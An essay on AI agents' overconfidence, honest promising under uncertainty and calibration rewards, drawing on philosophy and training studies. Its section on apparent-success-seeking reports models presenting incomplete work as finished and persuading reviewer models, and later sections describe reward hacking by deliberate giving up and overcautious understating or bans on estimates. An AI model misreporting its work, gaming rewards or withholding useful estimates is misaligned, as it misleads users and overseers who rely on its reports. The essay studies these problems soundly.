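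A model's decisions may not reflect even the information it has internally. Ackerman compared models' choices in the Delegate Game with the uncertainty in the probabilities they had assigned to the possible answers. The correlation approached 0.5 in the best case, higher than the 0.3 he found using actual correctness. So some models do act on an internal signal, but the signal is a mediocre guide. The probability a model gave to its chosen answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. When models chose to answer a question in the game, their answer also differed from their earlier one nearly 30% of the time.

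Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model is told that its earlier answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong, but isn't shown that answer, and has to choose again. To avoid repeating the answer, it has to work out what it would have chosen. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Only three OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, succeeded on both question sets in a way Ackerman couldn't explain by some other strategy, such as picking at random. Yet GPT-4.1 did poorly at the Delegate Game, where it answered too often. It could apparently predict its answers but couldn't reliably judge whether they would be right.

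### Reporting a planted concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) directly changed the internal states that a model was supposed to report. He recorded the internal activity associated with a word such as "dust", added that pattern to the model's activity while it was answering, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model succeeded only if it reported the injected thought before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't infer the answer from its own text.

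Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the pattern at the best place and strength. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one. The result shows that a model's report can depend on its internal state, though it seldom did here. Lindsey had told the model that injections were possible. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept. An injected concept is also much simpler to report than the chance of finishing a task.

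Models' limited access to their own states explains well why their forecasts distinguish poorly between tasks. It doesn't explain why those forecasts are more often too high than too low. A model with no access to its own states could still learn that it completes 40% of jobs of a given type and forecast 40% every time. Some other factor must therefore push stated confidence up.

### What a score of 1 or 0 rewards

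Developers now train models heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, software or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In the simplest scheme a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0. If the chance of success is p and the model states a confidence q, its expected score is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

The score doesn't depend on the stated confidence q, so a model that says 95% gets the same score as one that says 30% for the same result, and neither is corrected. The scheme also has no penalty for failure. This puts the break-even threshold for accepting a job at zero, so a model trained this way has no reason to decline a task that it has any chance of completing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training on such scores often worsens calibration and leads models to give more wrong answers.

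Indifference alone would let confidence drift either way. A grader who likes confident reports adds a push in one direction. Suppose the grader gives a small bonus b for each unit of stated confidence. The expected score becomes

p + b · q

which is highest at q = 1, however small b is and however unlikely success is. Graders needn't intend this. If they can't easily check the work, a report that sounds sure of itself may simply persuade them more often.

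The best evidence that rewards can set the direction of the error comes from *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), where the scoring scheme used in training determined whether models came out relatively overconfident or relatively underconfident. The paper doesn't show which rewards made any particular commercial model overconfident. Ackerman's results fit the idea that developers' training choices matter. OpenAI's models leaned significantly towards answering instead of delegating in all but one of their tests. Some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate who had been right every time, which a lack of self-knowledge can't explain.

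### Signs that models seek apparent success

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an essay by Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives some of the most detailed observations. They come from his use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult projects, often in long unsupervised runs. The models regularly left out parts of a job and then presented it as finished. They almost never said unprompted that they might have done something badly. When they did report failure, they tended to attribute it to causes outside their control.

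When Greenblatt asked whether a model had completed all of its instructions, it typically replied at once that it hadn't. In one case, he asked a model to change how a program handled simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, and described this as an "additive approach" that kept compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had made the change, it said no. This suggests a habit of overselling rather than poor self-knowledge, because the model had the correct information, or could easily have got it, when it wrote the misleading report.

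Greenblatt calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and expects that its main cause is how developers grade work that is hard to check. In his experience the problem was worst on such work. That fits his explanation, but it also fits limited self-knowledge, because the model can't easily check the work either. He also used other models as reviewers, and the models' write-ups sometimes persuaded them to accept claims of success even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. This is stronger evidence for his explanation, because if graders during training are as easy to persuade, training will reward models for persuading them.

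Greenblatt's observations are one user's experience, and he says that his unusually hard projects make the behaviour more common. They also concern reports of past work, so they don't test whether a habit of sounding successful spreads to forecasts, though it plausibly could. GPT-5.2 is harder to reconcile with some versions of the reward explanation, because it underestimated its success at fixing bugs by 17 points. That result is consistent with a score that ignores confidence, but not with a strong and general preference for confident forecasts.

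### What tools do to confidence

An agent's confidence can also change with what its tools return. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning to use it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter, which runs short programs, for mathematics. To make the three conditions comparable, they averaged the model's confidence only over questions it got wrong in all three, where an ideal forecaster's confidence would have been close to zero.

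| Questions | Tool | No tool | Told to use the tool | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while the code interpreter made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message. A search nearly always returns something, and a passage that shares words with the question can seem to support an answer when it doesn't. The model may also become more confident simply because it has searched.

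Search was tested only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the difference could be partly due to the subject rather than the tool. In the middle column for code, the model was told to use the interpreter but not trained to, and its accuracy fell on all three mathematics sets, from 63.4% to 48.6% on MATH-500. Its confidence may have fallen because its programs kept failing. The trained version is better evidence, since its accuracy rose to 77.0% while its confidence in wrong answers fell further.

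That last result also complicates the reward explanation. Reinforcement learning raised confidence in wrong answers when the model searched and lowered it when the model ran code. Training a model to succeed therefore doesn't always make it more overconfident, because the effect also depends on the information the model receives while working.

Even the trained model with the interpreter was nearly 90% sure of its wrong answers. The finding suggests that an agent should be more careful about promising research than about promising a calculation it can check. But the model stated its confidence only after answering, and nobody has shown that the same split appears in the forecasts of larger agents. Running code also doesn't guarantee a correct result, since a program can finish without errors and still do the wrong thing.

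### Will greater capability fix the problem?

Overconfidence on a fixed set of tasks will look smaller as models become more capable, whatever its cause. A model that always gives itself a 95% chance of success is overconfident by 35 percentage points when it succeeds on 60% of tasks, but by only 5 points when it succeeds on 90%, even though it has not become any better at judging its own abilities. Users tend to give more capable models harder tasks, where the gap can widen again. A fair test therefore has to use harder tasks as models improve.

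If models misjudge their abilities because they learned from text about people and earlier models, greater capability alone won't fix the problem. The faster models improve, the more their abilities will differ from those the text describes. Developers could add descriptions of the new model to its training data, but they can measure its success rates only once it exists, and further training may change those rates. A more capable model also still can't observe its own speed without a clock.

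There is more reason for optimism about limited access. Ackerman found stronger signs of self-knowledge in newer models, and Lindsey's two most capable models did best. Among Lindsey's other models, though, capability and performance were only loosely related, and models with only their initial training on text showed no net ability to detect planted concepts. Later training therefore seems to matter at least as much as capability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Rivera and Africa used light additional training to raise detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms.

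Better access to its own states would still help a model mainly with short tasks. Even a model that can predict its next word can't predict the result of a day's programming without doing much of the programming. A more capable model may be able to rehearse longer tasks by reasoning first, but if people then give it week-long jobs, those will again be too long to rehearse. It may gain more from a better general sense of which jobs are hard, which doesn't require access to its own states.

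The reward explanation gives the least reason to expect that greater capability will fix the problem. If training rewards looking successful, a more capable model may just get better at looking successful. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that the behaviour he saw will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable work, but he expects something similar to persist where even experts find the work hard to check. The file-review experiments by Smyth and colleagues give some support to his expectation that the problem will persist, because more capable models were no more honest about incomplete work.

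Whether more capable models will judge themselves better when they use tools depends on what the tools return. A stronger model may read search results more critically, but Xuan and colleagues trained only models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, so they couldn't tell how the effect of tools on self-judgment changes with size. If missing feedback causes the misjudgment, an agent that gets a clear signal when it is wrong should judge itself better at any level of capability. Without that signal, a more capable agent may only defend its answers more fluently.

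## What does an honest promise require when success is uncertain?

Even an AI agent that judged its own abilities perfectly would often be unsure of the outcome. Suppose it knows it has a 60% chance of fixing a bug by tonight, and the user asks whether it will. If it says yes, it overstates its chances, but if it says no, it turns down a job it would probably complete. Philosophers have long argued about what people may promise in this position, and much of what they say applies to AI agents too.

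### What Searle's conditions leave out

The standard analysis of promising comes from the philosopher John Searle. Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, listed nine conditions for a sincere and non-defective promise, and he kept them in a longer version published in 1969. Some concern language and understanding. The others require, roughly, that:

- the speaker describes a future act of their own;
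- the hearer wants the act done, and the speaker believes this;
- it isn't obvious to both of them that the speaker would do it anyway;
- the speaker intends to do it;
- the speaker intends the words to create an obligation to do it.

The list doesn't include being able to do the act. Searle thought a separate condition unnecessary, because anyone who intends to do something must think it possible. But the act may still be impossible, or possible but unlikely.

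An insincere promise fails the intention condition, as when an agent says "I'll check again at six" just to end the conversation. Searle still counts this as a promise because the speaker takes responsibility for having the intention. That is why it would be absurd to say "I promise to do it, but I don't intend to." Ogleznev (2019), in *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?*, argues that an insincere promise is not a promise. Searle's view is better for the person relying on the promise, because under Ogleznev's view a speaker could escape the obligation by not meaning it.

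Ogleznev also describes "polite promises", which the linguist Inge Egner studied in some West African cultures. There, a person may say "I will come to the ceremony" to show that they care about the relationship, and nobody expects them to come. A chatbot's "I'll remember that" can resemble one. But a polite promise is harmless only when both sides recognise it as one, and a user who has just mentioned a shellfish allergy will probably take the chatbot literally.

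An impossible promise can meet all of Searle's conditions. An agent that has no scheduler but wrongly assumes it can send a reminder may intend to send one, in whatever sense an agent intends anything. To count this promise as defective, Tang and colleagues need the stronger condition that the speaker can actually perform the act.

An overconfident promise can pass even that test. An agent that gives itself a 90% chance of fixing the bug when the real chance is 60% may well be able to fix it. It also intends to fix it and accepts the obligation, but it lacks good reason to expect success. Requiring certainty would go too far, because a promise has a point only when there is some doubt. In Searle's example, a happily married man who promises his wife that he won't desert her in the next week will worry her more than he comforts her.

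### How much confidence does a promise need?

Marušić (2012) argues in *Belief and Difficult Action* that a sincere promise requires the speaker to believe outright that they will keep it. "I promise to fix it" makes the same promise as "I will fix it, I promise", which includes the assertion "I will fix it." Since you can't sincerely assert what you don't believe, you can't sincerely promise it either. A 66% chance isn't enough for such a belief. If a friend's train has a 66% chance of being on time, you can't sincerely say that it will be. By the same reasoning, an agent that knows it has a 60% chance of success can't sincerely promise success with a plain "yes".

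Marušić doesn't say what probability would be enough, and calls the question puzzling. Liberman (2019), in *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, suggests that the answer depends on how much the promise matters, including how much the other person relies on it and what they have already spent in expectation of it. This resembles the break-even rule for accepting a job, which requires a higher chance of success when failure would do more harm.

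Accepting a job and promising success are separate decisions. If success would do as much good as failure would do harm, an agent with a 60% chance of success should take the job, but it should also tell the user about the 40% chance of failure.

Sincerity doesn't excuse an overconfident AI agent. Liberman argues that people who make promises need a realistic view of their own abilities, though they can be wrong if the error isn't their fault. She points out that most people overestimate themselves, and that political candidates could learn about this bias and correct for it, perhaps with regular reality checks from their staff. An agent usually can't look up its own success rate, but its operator often can. An operator that has this record and still lets the agent overpromise shares the blame for the broken promises.

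### When the doubt is about skill

Requiring good evidence of success seems to rule out some of the most important promises people make. *Promising against the Evidence* (Marušić, 2013) gives the examples of promising to spend one's life with a spouse, despite the divorce rate, and deciding to quit smoking, which often takes eight to ten attempts. It argues that such promises can be responsible when keeping them is up to the promiser, because people then decide what they will do based on what is worth doing. On this account, treating their own record as a forecast would mean denying that they have a choice.

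On his definition, an act is up to someone if they could fail only by ceasing to try. In Marshall's interview *evidence agency and bad faith*, he illustrates this with a marathon that assigns places by lottery. A runner has an 80% chance of getting a place and, given a place, an 80% chance of running the race. An outsider would put the chance of both at 64%. The runner has to treat the lottery as a matter of luck, so the most they can decide is to run if they get a place. Running is up to them, so they should treat the 20% chance of not running as a sign of how hard they will have to train.

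Fixing the bug is more like the lottery. An agent can keep trying all evening and never find the cause, so success isn't up to it, and Marušić's argument doesn't justify saying "yes". He likewise concludes that someone trying to make ten carbon copies in one attempt, an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, can't sincerely promise to succeed.

Trying again doesn't necessarily bring success under an agent's control. If its attempts were independent, three of them would raise a 60% chance to 94% (1 − 0.4³). However, *Continue or Restart?* showed that coding agents tend to succeed or fail repeatedly on the same tasks. If an agent can always fix six in ten such bugs and never the other four, its chance stays at 60% however often it tries. The agent also has to recognise which attempt worked.

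D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, recommend promising only to try when success is uncertain. They describe a friend with an unreliable car who offers to meet you at the station at five. If the friend promises to come and the car won't start, you can fairly complain that they should never have promised. If they had promised only to try, you would have known to make other plans in case. But an earthquake would excuse the friend whichever promise they had made. An agent whose logs show that it fails on four in ten such bugs is like the friend with the unreliable car, so it can't excuse a broken promise by saying that the bug turned out to be hard.

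Marušić accepts promises to try in cases like this, such as when a train may be late. Liberman would even allow an outright promise if the doubt comes from outside factors and both sides know about it. In her example, a farmer promises his daughter the farm although they both know the government may seize it for a highway.

It isn't entirely clear whether Liberman would treat an agent's limited skill as an external factor. She counts doubts about one's own abilities as external if those abilities are beyond one's control, which fits an agent that can't improve its skill before tonight. But she also says that a driver new to city traffic who doubts they can navigate a crowded airport has an internal doubt, which would make the promise impermissible. Either way, she and the other philosophers agree that the agent shouldn't give an unqualified "yes" to a user who doesn't know the odds.

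### When the doubt is about follow-through

In an example that D'Cruz and Kalef trace to a 1986 paper by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate has to decide whether to promise a review. He could write it, but given his record, he probably won't. The paper is about whether what people ought to do depends on what they would actually do. If it doesn't, he should accept, because the best thing he can do is accept and write the review. If it does, he should decline, because accepting will probably leave the editor without a review.

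Suppose the professor's review would be worth 10 to the editor, another reviewer's would be worth 6, and having no review would be worth 0. If the professor has a 30% chance of writing his, accepting is worth 3 to the editor on average, while declining is worth 6 because the editor can use the other reviewer. He should accept only if his chance is above 60%. The calculation is the same whether he is lazy or slow. We can criticise him if he could write the review but chooses not to, but his ability to write it doesn't help the editor.

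Marušić is more lenient. He thinks the professor may promise if he takes his record seriously when planning the review and comes to believe he will write it. The plan only has to make success credible, even if the evidence as a whole is still against it. D'Cruz and Kalef reply that an editor who had no backup and later learned of the professor's record could fairly rebuke him. The review's importance gives him a reason to try hard, but not to invite someone else to rely on him. They think he should promise only to try until he overcomes the habit.

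In *What's wrong with promising to try?* (2017), Marušić argues that it is always wrong to promise only to try when the act is entirely up to the promiser, because this makes a possible choice look like bad luck. His usual example is someone who promises to try to be faithful. Liberman rejects both the outright promise and the promise to try in such cases, and recommends improving the odds first, for example by asking a colleague to check on the paper every day. Odysseus did something similar when he had himself tied to the mast instead of promising his crew that he would resist the sirens.

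Changing the odds is also the best option for an agent that may forget to send a reminder. Marušić might say that sending it is up to the agent, since the agent fails only by not acting, but his defence depends on resolve that lasts until the moment of temptation. Without further training, an agent's present resolve can affect a later run only through the text it will see then, a stored record, or a scheduled task. A scheduled task works best because it doesn't require the agent to notice the right moment.

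An agent also has less reason than a person to expect to succeed where others have failed. *The Promising Puzzle* argues that it is always morally problematic to promise something that your evidence suggests you won't do, but that people often have evidence that they will keep promises many others have broken. D'Cruz and Kalef similarly allow that a lover may have private evidence of being more faithful than average, or a distinctive plan for staying faithful. For an agent, the relevant record comes from other runs of the same model in the same set-up. It can hardly claim a stronger character than its copies, but it can point to a difference in the set-up, such as a reminder it has already scheduled.

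An AI agent also can't assume that promising will make it more likely to act. Liberman mentions promises that do this for people, as when a runner finishes a marathon to avoid letting down a partner. But the announcements that Shi and colleagues assigned to models in one-shot games had little effect on what most of the models did.

### What the user gains from each answer

A qualified answer is useful if it helps the user make a better plan. Suppose it is noon, and having the bug fixed by tomorrow is worth $100 to the user. A colleague is certain to fix it for $30, but only if asked by six. The agent costs nothing and has a 60% chance of success. If it succeeds, there is a 50% chance it will finish by six.

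| What the agent says | What the user does | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I'll fix it tonight." | Relies on the agent | $60 |
| "There's a 60% chance I'll fix it." | Asks the colleague at once | $70 |
| "At six, I'll tell you whether it's fixed." | Asks the colleague at six if it isn't | $79 |
| "I'll warn you by six if I'm going to fail", and it always does | Asks the colleague if warned | $88 |
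| The same promise, but it foresees only 35% of its failures | Asks the colleague if warned | $70 |

With the report at six, for example, the user has a 30% chance of a free fix worth $100 and a 70% chance of paying the colleague, which leaves $70. The average is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 70 = $79. These amounts are invented, and others would change the ranking. If the colleague charged $60, hearing "60%" wouldn't change the user's plan to rely on the agent.

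Stating a probability lets users weigh the risk against their own stakes, which the agent often doesn't know. However, the probability is only as good as the agent's calibration. If an overconfident agent says 80% when the real chance is 60%, a user who would accept 80% but not 60% will rely on it and be no better off than with a plain "yes". A probability also doesn't commit the agent to doing anything, so the user needs a promise as well.

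**A promise to warn early** is most useful if the agent can recognise failure in time, which current agents often can't do. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, coding agents declared only 35% of their failed runs impossible, the figure used in the last row of the table. That row still overstates the benefit of the promise, because it assumes that every warning arrives by six.

A promise to report at a fixed time is safer because the agent only has to check whether the bug is fixed, not predict failure. If the agent mistakes an apparent fix for a real one, the report loses much of its value. An early report or warning gives the user a chance to release the agent from the job, which is the user's decision to make, as in the experiment by Wei and colleagues.

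A conditional promise works well if the condition is a fact that the agent can check early and that largely decides the outcome. For example, an agent might say, "If the fault is in our own code, I'll fix it tonight; if it's in the payment provider's, I can't." The user may then know within minutes whether to call the colleague. An agent that says "I'll fix it unless it turns out to be too hard" has promised almost nothing.

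Marušić argues that adding a condition to a promise made in the face of temptation creates a dilemma. If the condition excuses every serious temptation, the promiser hasn't really committed to anything, and if it doesn't, the original doubt remains. When the doubt is about skill, an agent can sometimes avoid this dilemma by investigating a bug before promising to fix it. Liberman adds that if a condition isn't met, the promiser owes nothing, not even an apology. The agent should therefore also promise, unconditionally, to tell the user whether the condition was met.

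**A promise to try** lets the user know that there is a risk of failure, but not how large it is. It also leaves unclear how much trying is enough. Pruss (2020) imagines someone who has promised to try to email a paper. The first attempt fails because of a temporary problem, and when the software offers to resend the message, the person clicks "No" because they have already tried. Nobody would accept that excuse, so one failed attempt isn't always enough to keep such a promise. An agent makes the same excuse if it stops after one tool call times out and reports that it tried.

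D'Cruz and Kalef admit that it is hard to know whether someone has tried their utmost. This is easier with AI agents, because software can record what they do. An agent can promise a definite amount of effort, such as "I'll work on this until six, or until I've spent $5", and the user or operator can check the record afterwards. An agent can spend both time and money waiting or repeating itself, so these limits don't guarantee serious work, but they make a vague promise partly checkable.

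**A smaller promise** covers only the part of the job that the agent is confident it can deliver. It helps only if that part is useful by itself. Liberman notes that an editor who needs a finished paper gains nothing from a promise to complete its first section. But a test that reliably reproduces the bug would save the colleague time even if the agent never finds the cause.

The agent can combine several of these in a short answer: "I have about a 60% chance of fixing this tonight. At six I'll tell you whether the fix passes the tests. If I don't have a fix by then, I'll send you what I've found." It should schedule the six o'clock message before it makes this promise.

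### Promising less than one expects to deliver

An agent can avoid broken promises by promising very little. If it expects to finish a fix tonight, it can promise it by Friday, almost never be late, and often please the user by delivering early. By the strictest standard of evidence, this promise is faultless, because the agent has every reason to expect to keep it.

A promise to try can still mislead. D'Cruz and Kalef describe a car salesman who takes a small deposit on Friday but will promise only to try to hold the car until Monday. People normally say "I'll try" when something might prevent them from succeeding, but nothing prevents the salesman from holding the car. He says it to hurry the buyer. An agent that says "I'll try to remind you" gives the same false impression if it has a working scheduler and only has to use it. A late deadline can also mislead, since it suggests that the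 agent doesn't expect to finish much sooner.

The user may then make a worse plan. In the example with the colleague, suppose the agent has a 90% chance of fixing the bug but says 60% to be safe. The user pays the colleague and comes out $70 ahead, but relying on the agent would have been worth $90 on average. The agent's understatement loses the user $20 on average without hurting the agent's record.

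Understating a forecast is also different from making a cautious promise. If the agent says "60%" when it believes 90%, its forecast is false. If it promises Friday when it expects to finish tonight, the promise isn't false, and a cautious deadline can be what the user needs. But the promise may suggest that the agent expects to need until Friday, which it can avoid by also giving its estimate. In the earlier example of nine logged jobs, it could say, "This usually takes about 11 minutes, and I'll report back within 40 whether or not it's done." The user can use the first number to decide whether to wait and the second to plan around a meeting.

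Developers can cause the same loss with rules that are too cautious. If they applied ChatGPT's apparent ban on time estimates to an agent that really does keep working, users would not get the estimate they need to plan.

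## How can training reward honest estimates and promises?

To make an honest promise, a model needs a sound estimate of its own chances of success, but training usually scores it 1 for success and 0 for failure, whatever confidence it states. Operators can give the model better instructions or check its replies, but neither improves that estimate. Several research groups have instead changed the score so that a model scores lower when its stated confidence is wrong.

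### Why squared error rewards the truth

Developers usually can't read a model's beliefs, so they can't directly reward it for reporting them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that they can still reward answers that turn out to be true, and a model then does best by giving the answers it believes most likely. The outcome of a single job can't prove a 70% forecast true or false, but if forecasts are rewarded using the Brier score, a model likewise does best by reporting the probability it believes.

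Suppose a model has a chance p of success and states a confidence q. Its squared error is (1 − q)² if it succeeds and q² if it fails, so on average it is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the model's stated chance, q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals the true chance, p. The model therefore gets the lowest average penalty by stating its true chance. If that chance is 60%, its average penalty is 0.24 when it says 60% and 0.33 when it says 90%. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

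Some sensible-looking scores don't reward honest estimates. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A model with a 60% chance of success then has an average penalty of 0.48 if it says 60%, but only 0.40 if it says 100%. Training on that score would teach the model to exaggerate.

Even a proper scoring rule rewards accuracy only about the outcome the grader records. If a bug fix has a 60% chance of being right, and the tests also pass a fifth of the wrong fixes, the model scores best by saying 68%. That is an honest estimate of the chance that the tests pass, but the user will probably read it as the chance that the bug is gone.

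### Rewarding success and accurate confidence together

A model trained only to minimise squared error could do well by failing on purpose. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, has no error at all. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani, Puri and colleagues, avoids this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which also pays for success. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

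y − (q − y)²

A model that states its true chance p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberate failure earns nothing. The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

Some proper scores cannot replace the squared error here. The logarithmic score is proper, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. If a model's reward is 1 for success minus the logarithmic penalty, honestly stating a 60% chance of success yields about −0.07 on average, which is worse than the zero it could get by predicting failure and then failing on purpose. Raising the reward for success helps, but for any fixed reward, deliberate failure still scores higher when the chance of success is small enough.

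Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with downloadable weights, on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the necessary paragraphs from each training question so that the model would meet some questions it couldn't answer reliably. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, discussed its possible errors and stated a confidence. They trained another copy on mathematics. The table compares RLCR with the ordinary reward for correctness.

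| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Average calibration gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Ordinary | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Ordinary | 72.9% | 26 | 0.47 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 10 | 0.67 |
| Six other subjects, after training on HotpotQA | Ordinary | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

The ordinary model's figures on HotpotQA match those of a model that always reports 100% confidence. Training with RLCR nearly eliminated the gap between stated confidence and accuracy there, without a noticeable loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar subjects, the RLCR model's stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

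Much of the improvement came from learning how often the model is right overall. RLCR lowered the Brier score on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that assigned 62% confidence to every answer would have scored about 0.24. The AUROC of 0.69 shows that the RLCR-trained model also learned to separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

The reward mattered much more than the instruction to discuss uncertainty. That instruction only reduced the ordinary model's gap on HotpotQA from 37 points to 34, while the RLCR model had a gap of 9 points even without the discussion.

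A developer could also leave the model unchanged and train a second one to judge its answers. In mathematics, such a judge had the same 10-point gap as RLCR and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78. RLCR did better on unfamiliar subjects and doesn't require running two models.

All of these confidences are after-the-fact, so they don't show whether RLCR would improve the in-advance forecasts that a commitment needs.

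### When a small chance earns too little

Under RLCR, an honest model with a 10% chance of success earns only 0.01 on average, hardly more than it would by giving up. Xuan and colleagues found that this can matter in practice. They trained small agents to answer questions using a search engine, and compared RLCR with a version that gives the squared error a weight λ of one third:

y − λ(q − y)²

With that weight, an honest 10% chance earns 0.07, so trying is worth considerably more. They also designed a "margin-separated" reward, which pays

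- 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) for a correct answer;
- −β₂q² for a wrong one.

A correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. Under RLCR, by contrast, any answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, whether it is correct or wrong. The table shows how the smallest agent, Qwen2.5-3B, did on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that was also part of its training.

| Reward | Accuracy | Average calibration gap | AUROC |
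|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 53 points | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 9 | 0.94 |
| Squared error with weight 1/3 | 44.5% | 31 | 0.68 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 30 | 0.70 |

RLCR produced by far the most accurate confidence estimates, but the agent got only about half as many answers right. Its published scores are consistent with an agent that always said either 0% or 100%, said 0% on about 69% of the questions, and got all of those wrong. It apparently gave up on many questions it could have learned to answer. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent scored well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

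The loss of accuracy depended on the model and the questions. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained with RLCR answered slightly more of the Natural Questions correctly than one trained only for correctness (65.2% against 61.1%). On SimpleQA, which it had not trained on, it was much less accurate (24.4% against 40.7%). Damani and colleagues may have avoided this problem because their model could answer most of its test questions, so it had more to gain from trying to answer.

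The margin reward is less new than it looks. When β₁ and β₂ both equal β, it can be rewritten as

(1 + β)y − β(q − y)²

This is the weighted reward with λ = β/(1 + β), multiplied by a constant. For example, β = ½ gives a weight of one third. When the two coefficients differ, honest estimates no longer maximise the reward. If β₁ is twice β₂, a model with a 50% chance of success gets the highest expected reward by stating 67%. The similar results in the last two rows of the table are therefore unsurprising, and the benefit over RLCR probably comes from giving success relatively more weight.

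In theory, a smaller weight on the squared error doesn't change which confidence earns the most reward, but both of these agents still had a gap of about 30 points. A developer can limit the loss of accuracy by choosing a smaller weight, but the agent may then learn less about its chances.

### Scoring each step against the final outcome

An agent needs to forecast the result of a whole job, which nobody knows until the job ends. Hathidara had an agent state, at every step, its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. When the attempt ended, the training procedure scored each statement with the reward 1 − (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It also rewarded success.

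In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B worked in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Training ran for 120 rounds, each with four tasks and six attempts at each task. Hathidara tried four versions of the reward. Depending on the version, the average calibration gap fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12. The agent completed 19% to 20% of the tasks after training, compared with 20% before, so better calibration didn't noticeably reduce its ability.

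Hathidara acknowledges that much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to attempts that succeeded, presumably because failed attempts ran much longer. The untrained agent's confidence averaged 47.5%, and training lowered it to between 8% and 16%. An agent that reported 5.7% confidence at every step would have had almost no calibration gap and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so some were hardly better than an agent giving that constant estimate.

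Part of the remaining gap may come from the reward itself. To keep the agent from always saying 0% or 100%, one version added a bonus of 0.4q(1 − q), which is largest at 50%. With this bonus, the most profitable confidence is no longer p but

(p + 0.2)/1.4

An agent with no chance of success then does best by saying 14%, and one with a 5.7% chance does best by saying 18%. The agent trained with this version stated 16% on average and kept a gap of 11.5 points. Two versions that instead rewarded spread around the average confidence for the task ended with gaps of about 5 points.

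The agent learned something beyond the base rate. At the first step, before it had seen the result of any action, training raised its AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Among the tenth of early steps where it was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% after.

Most of this gain came from the agent recognising which tasks it would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant change in any version. One reason may be that all six attempts at a task often end the same way, so the agent learns about the task but sees no contrast between good and bad attempts.

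The training therefore helps an agent more with deciding what to promise than with warning the user that an attempt is going wrong. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the agent did get somewhat better at telling successful attempts from failing ones early on, but Hathidara couldn't tell whether the confidence reward caused this.

A separate experiment on recorded online-shopping tasks compared six ways of scoring confidence. One of them, the plain distance between confidence and outcome, rewards exaggeration. All six still produced AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 when the reward ignored confidence. So a developer who only wants to rank jobs may not need a proper scoring rule, but a developer whose users will plan around a figure like "70%" does.

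### Training models to estimate what a job will cost

Lin and colleagues, who found that leading models misjudge their remaining budgets, also trained smaller models to do better. They mainly used Qwen2.5-7B and box-pushing puzzles. As before, the model had to either give a range for the tokens it still needed or declare the task impossible.

Training on example answers, without reinforcement learning, raised the share of correct judgements about whether the task was still possible from 25.5% to about 90%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and needed only to learn how to express it. The model may instead have learned the base rate, as Hathidara's agent did. If nine in ten attempts fail, a model that always says "impossible" is right 90% of the time. The puzzles were hard enough that the much larger Qwen3-235B completed only 7% of them. Longer training on examples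 also made the model say "possible" less often.

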